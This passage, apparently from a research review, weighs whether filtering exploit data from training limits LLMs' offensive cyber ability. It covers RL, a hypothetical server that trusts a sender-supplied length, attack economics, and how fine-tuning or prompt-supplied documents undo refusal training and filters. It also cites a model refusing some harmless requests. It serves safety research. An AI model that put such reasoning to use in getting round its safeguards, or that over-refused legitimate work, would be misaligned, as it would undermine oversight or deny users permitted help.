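The tests that found no new abilities may also understate what RL can do for agents. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives two possible reasons for the limit it found: the models explored too few different approaches, and they didn't interact with an environment over several turns, so they could not gain new experience. Agents that write exploits do interact in this way.

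Where a developer should filter depends on which side is right. If RL mostly sharpens existing skills, the most important factor is whether the base model has any chance of writing an exploit. Removing security tasks from RL would then leave the underlying skill in place, while a thorough pretraining filter could leave RL with no successes to reward. If RL can build new techniques step by step, even a thorough pretraining filter might only delay them.

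Researchers could use the Kimi models to test whether RL mostly sharpens existing skills. They could give Kimi K3 several hundred attempts at each exploit task that the filtered K3.1 Pro solved within three attempts. If K3 solved nearly all of them, the later training mainly made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If many tasks remained unsolved, the later training probably added new skills, even without the security data. No one appears to have published such a test.

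## Can data controls alone remove a skill that rests on reasoning?

Experiments have not yet answered the central question, so much of the debate rests on a general argument that no filter can keep a capable model from attacking software. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this argument most directly in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They write that many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works, not from memorised exploit text, and that removing exploit examples therefore leaves the ability in place, particularly for little-used software that never appeared in the training data. They cite earlier papers but do not compare filtered and unfiltered models, so their case depends heavily on this argument.

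The argument has four premises:

1. Exploiting a flaw takes attack-specific knowledge plus general skills, such as tracing what a program does, debugging and planning.
2. Ordinary programming data teaches the general skills.
3. A capable model can rebuild much of the specific knowledge from code, documents and feedback.
4. Filtering removes only the specific knowledge.

If all four premises are true, filtering makes attacks harder but does not remove the skill. Some attacks could remain out of reach, because the third premise covers only "much" of the knowledge. The premises also give no reason to think that filtering matters less for little-known programs than for famous ones. If a model never read about a billing program, there were no exploit examples for that program to filter out, but the model may need general attack techniques there as much as anywhere else.

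### Knowledge and general skill

Tests of Kimi K3 give some support to the first premise. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability than in basic security knowledge. Those models were better at keeping a long operation coherent, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a confirmed result.

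Specific knowledge may matter more than this suggests. *CyberFactory* (2026) turned public records of real vulnerabilities into training tasks and used them to train OpenAegis from Qwen 3.5. With a one-hour limit, OpenAegis reproduced 58.1 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, while Qwen 3.5 reproduced 29.6 percent. If the ability depended almost entirely on general skill, security training should not have nearly doubled the score.

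But OpenAegis also learned a way of working from its training data. On every task, the teacher model that produced the data read the source, explored, tested ideas against evidence and refined them. After training, OpenAegis checked its work more systematically and needed fewer tool calls. Some of the gain therefore came from better debugging, and the published result does not separate that from new knowledge about flaws.

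*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that skill at understanding and writing code carries over directly to finding and exploiting flaws, and that developers have commercial reasons to keep improving coding skill whatever happens in security.

Ordinary programming leaves out part of an attacker's work, which is searching a working program for what its author overlooked. A programmer usually starts from a reported failure and stops once it is fixed. Kimi K3 was good at fixing such failures but poor at exploits, so coding skill alone is evidently not enough. The premise, however, is only that programming teaches the tracing, debugging and planning that exploits also require, and the filtered K3.1 Pro's large gain over K3 is hard to explain otherwise.

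### Rebuilding what the filter removed

The third premise is the most doubtful. Specialists took years to develop some attack techniques, and a model may not find them at a reasonable cost. As with the padlock in the previous section, the cost depends heavily on partial feedback. In an example with invented numbers, a technique combines three unusual ideas, the model has a 1 in 50 chance of trying each one, and each attempt costs $40. Finding the technique costs $5 million on average if there is no visible effect until all three ideas are in place, but only about $6,000 if each correct idea has a visible effect.

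An attacker may not need the model to rediscover a technique, though. Filtering removes a write-up from one model's training data but leaves it on the internet, where an agent can find it or a person can copy it into the prompt. The filtered biology models answered questions well when given the right abstract. A model given a technique for the first time may use it less fluently than one trained on a thousand examples, and an agent needs the right search terms to find it. Both are handicaps, but much smaller ones than having to invent the technique.

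The objection about limited time and computing power is stronger when the target is live and an agent may get only a few tries before someone notices.

Weaker models may not manage the third step. The smaller agents that failed at esoteric languages had the same tools as the ones that succeeded. The argument therefore applies only to capable models, and Zhuo and colleagues should say so. Filtering probably explains little of the weakest models' failures, since a model that cannot learn a technique from a document would often get it wrong from memory too.

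### A program that trusts a stated length

The fourth premise holds only if a filter can remove the attack knowledge and leave the programming knowledge. This is hard, as a harmless example shows.

A small, hypothetical server program stores captions for photographs. Each message contains a caption and a number giving the caption's length. To confirm that the message arrived, the program sends back that many characters without checking the number against the caption's actual length. If the number is too large, the reply also includes whatever lies next to the caption in memory, which might be part of another user's message.

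When programmers find and fix this mistake, they usually leave several documents behind.

| Document | What it contains | What a model loses without such documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Replies include unrelated text when the stated length is too large | Practice at tracing a symptom to its cause |
| Patch | A new line rejects messages whose stated length is wrong | Examples of how to repair a missing check |
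| Test added with the patch | A message with a wrong length, and the correct response to it | Examples of how to confirm a repair |
| Secure-coding lesson | Never trust a length that the sender supplies | The habit of writing the check in the first place |

Each of these documents shows that the program accepts a number chosen by the sender without checking it. That is the fact an attacker needs, although none of the documents describes an attack. In the terms of *CyberDualEval*, the bug report is close to a security analysis and the test is a proof of concept. Going from there to an exploit takes hardly any further work for this flaw, because the unwanted reply is already a breach.

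Deleting all four documents might not be enough. Correctly written programs contain the same check, and a model that has read thousands of them could work out what happens when the check is missing. To remove the idea completely, a developer would have to remove much of the ordinary code that reads files and network messages from the training data.

Exploit data and coding data overlap less for the later stages of an attack than for finding flaws. For example, an attacker who can overwrite memory in a modern browser still needs further techniques to take control, and few bug reports or programming courses cover them. The two kinds of data are therefore much easier to separate at this stage, though not cleanly, and a filter could remove much of the exploit material with less damage to the model's coding ability.

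In practice, training collections mix offensive and defensive material. *CyberFactory* used the same public records to make tasks for triggering flaws, patching them and answering security questions. The source material for *MiST* includes catalogues of software weaknesses, attack patterns and defensive countermeasures.

Researchers who still try to separate offensive text from other text have to choose what to give up. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) rated texts from 0 to 10 and counted a text as offensive only if it gave enough technical detail to carry out an attack. That rule would probably keep all four documents about the caption program in the training data. The search terms used to collect its offensive text were broader and included "dynamic analysis", the everyday debugging method of watching a program while it runs.

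Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, built a scale for how practical and offensive a sentence is. Their keywords for the practical end include exploit terms, but also common C functions, processor register names and debuggers. They used the scale to mark sentences with a special token, not to delete them. A developer who used such a list to delete text would also lose much ordinary material on systems programming.

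### The price of filtering more widely

Developers could respond by removing more data, and some evidence supports doing so. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. They also mention a filter for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss that proved ineffective. For software, filtering out a whole field would mean removing security in general, and perhaps much of systems programming.

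Filtering out bug reports, patches and lessons could easily make a model's own code less safe. Public code contains many programs with missing checks, and nobody can remove them all, so the model would still learn from flawed programs but would have fewer examples that identify the mistakes. It would probably also become worse at debugging, since many security flaws are ordinary bugs that an outsider can trigger.

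Defenders would lose help in other ways. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs each offensive ability with a defensive one. For instance, it pairs building hacking tools with building security tools, and getting in through a technical flaw with secure development and closing off weak points. Attack skill is also useful for checking repairs, so a model that could not attack would be a poor choice for that task. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents scored better at repair in two private software environments and better at attack in three. Further attacks then exposed vulnerabilities that the initial tests had missed.

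Human education has faced the same problem. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites two earlier works that conclude competent defenders have to learn offensive techniques. These works propose supervision, codes of conduct and certification to reduce the risk. A company can withdraw a student's certificate or an employee's access far more easily than a downloaded model.

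No published study appears to have measured how much a cybersecurity filter makes a model less useful to programmers or defenders. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. The biology filters did little harm to other abilities. Moonshot has not published the unfiltered K3.1 Pro's coding score for comparison.

The closest measurements come from refusal training. When Lee and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse questions related to biological weapons, it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Their own method, which teaches the hazardous answers under the special token, reduced this to 33. For cybersecurity, they added more than 4,000 harmless security documents because harmless and hazardous knowledge are more closely related there than in biology. This doesn't measure filtering, but it suggests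 that a software filter would remove more harmless knowledge than a biology filter would.

They also found that models with more knowledge of the hazardous subject refused more selectively. This could be another drawback of filtering, since a model trained without text about attacks may not recognise a request for one. The evidence is fairly thin, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs, and the experiment varied the fine-tuning answers, not the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford could still train their token-filtered models to behave as intended on questions about medicine, the subject they had filtered out, so a lack of knowledge about a subject doesn't rule out sensible refusals.

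Wide filters might also make a model less capable in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when data are scarce, using no quality filter can be the best choice. The paper is about low-quality text, so its result applies only loosely here, but it is a reason not to assume that developers can discard data without making large models worse.

### What higher costs can buy

Even if filtering doesn't remove a skill, it may make the skill less profitable to use. Zhuo and colleagues describe an attacker who wants money from many victims and can accept failing often. Developing an exploit costs about the same whether the software has ten users or ten million, and they expect AI to lower that cost enough to make the many programs with few users worth attacking.

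Filtering out exploit examples could make some attacks unprofitable even if models can still carry them out. Suppose an attempt costs $40 and a filter lowers the chance of success from 10 percent to 2 percent. The average cost of a successful exploit rises from $400 to $2,000. If breaking into one company's in-house program brings in $1,000, the attack is profitable without the filter and loses money with it. For a popular program with 10,000 victims, the extra $1,600 is only 16 cents per victim. The filter could therefore protect one-off software best, even if it lowered the success rate equally everywhere. This seems a better argument for filtering than the hope that it will leave models unable to attack unfamiliar systems.

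Any protection from raising attackers' costs depends on model prices staying the same, however. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker who could switch to a cheaper model of similar skill would more than offset a fivefold cost increase from filtering. The tasks were relatively easy for both models, so the saving on hard exploits could be smaller.

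A filter may also give defenders more time. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. A few extra months could help a hospital or water company install fixes. But nobody has measured how many months filtering adds, and one developer can't maintain the lag alone. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did at least as well as the filtered K3.1 Pro, so attackers who wanted an open model already had an alternative.

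### Delay, partial protection or a fading advantage

Developers who filter training data generally present it as a way to limit attack skill. Moonshot aimed to avoid advancing the frontier, which a modest delay can achieve. Reflection also excluded exploit data from its first open-weight model, Beam, released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the resulting attack skill as competent but bounded. A developer can reasonably regard that as a success if the alternative was releasing a stronger attacker. AISI has also been favourable, saying in a separate post that removing harmful data can resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training, though this figure comes from the biology experiments.

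Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, considers filtering valuable but insufficient. In his experiments with Casper and others, the filtered models resisted a long period of fine-tuning but could use facts placed in the prompt. In their 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome. That view fits the later protein experiments better than Casper's more optimistic statement in the University of Oxford press release does.

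Zhuo and colleagues accept that filtering may slow misuse for a while, but they think such protections become less reliable as agents grow more capable and more widely available. Agents can look up information they lack, and a filter has to catch nearly everything because an attacker needs to succeed only sometimes.

The best evidence that filters won't become less effective as models improve comes from Rathi and Radford, whose medical filters had a larger effect in larger models. Their result may be compatible with filters becoming less effective for agents, because they measured what models knew without tools. The knowledge gap left by filtering could keep widening while agents get better at filling it from documents and experiments. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering. Filters seem more likely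 than not to become less effective for agents that can read and run code. A thorough filter could remain useful much longer for a model working offline against a target that gives little feedback.

### Other safeguards

Since filtering leaves general skill in place, developers combine it with other measures. A company that hosts its model can monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban customers, but a developer that releases its model's weights gives up these options.

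Refusal training stays with the model, but a determined attacker can often reverse it easily with further training. Reflection combined refusal training with data filtering in Beam. Averaged over several kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. At that compliance rate, users would sometimes have to work around the safeguard for legitimate tasks.

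Casper and colleagues recommend more research on training methods that make harmful fine-tuning harder, and on testing models against people who attempt it. They also discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer could then discover that the filter had failed while it could still withhold the weights, though staged release would not strengthen the filter itself.

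Another approach is to give defenders better access instead of trying to make every model worse at attacks. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this differential access. Zhuo and colleagues would go further and build strong offensive agents, keep them inside audited cyber ranges, and use what those agents find to train agents that only defend. The caption program shows a difficulty with the last step. A defensive agent has to learn why a missing length check is dangerous, and an attacker who obtains that agent can use the same knowledge.
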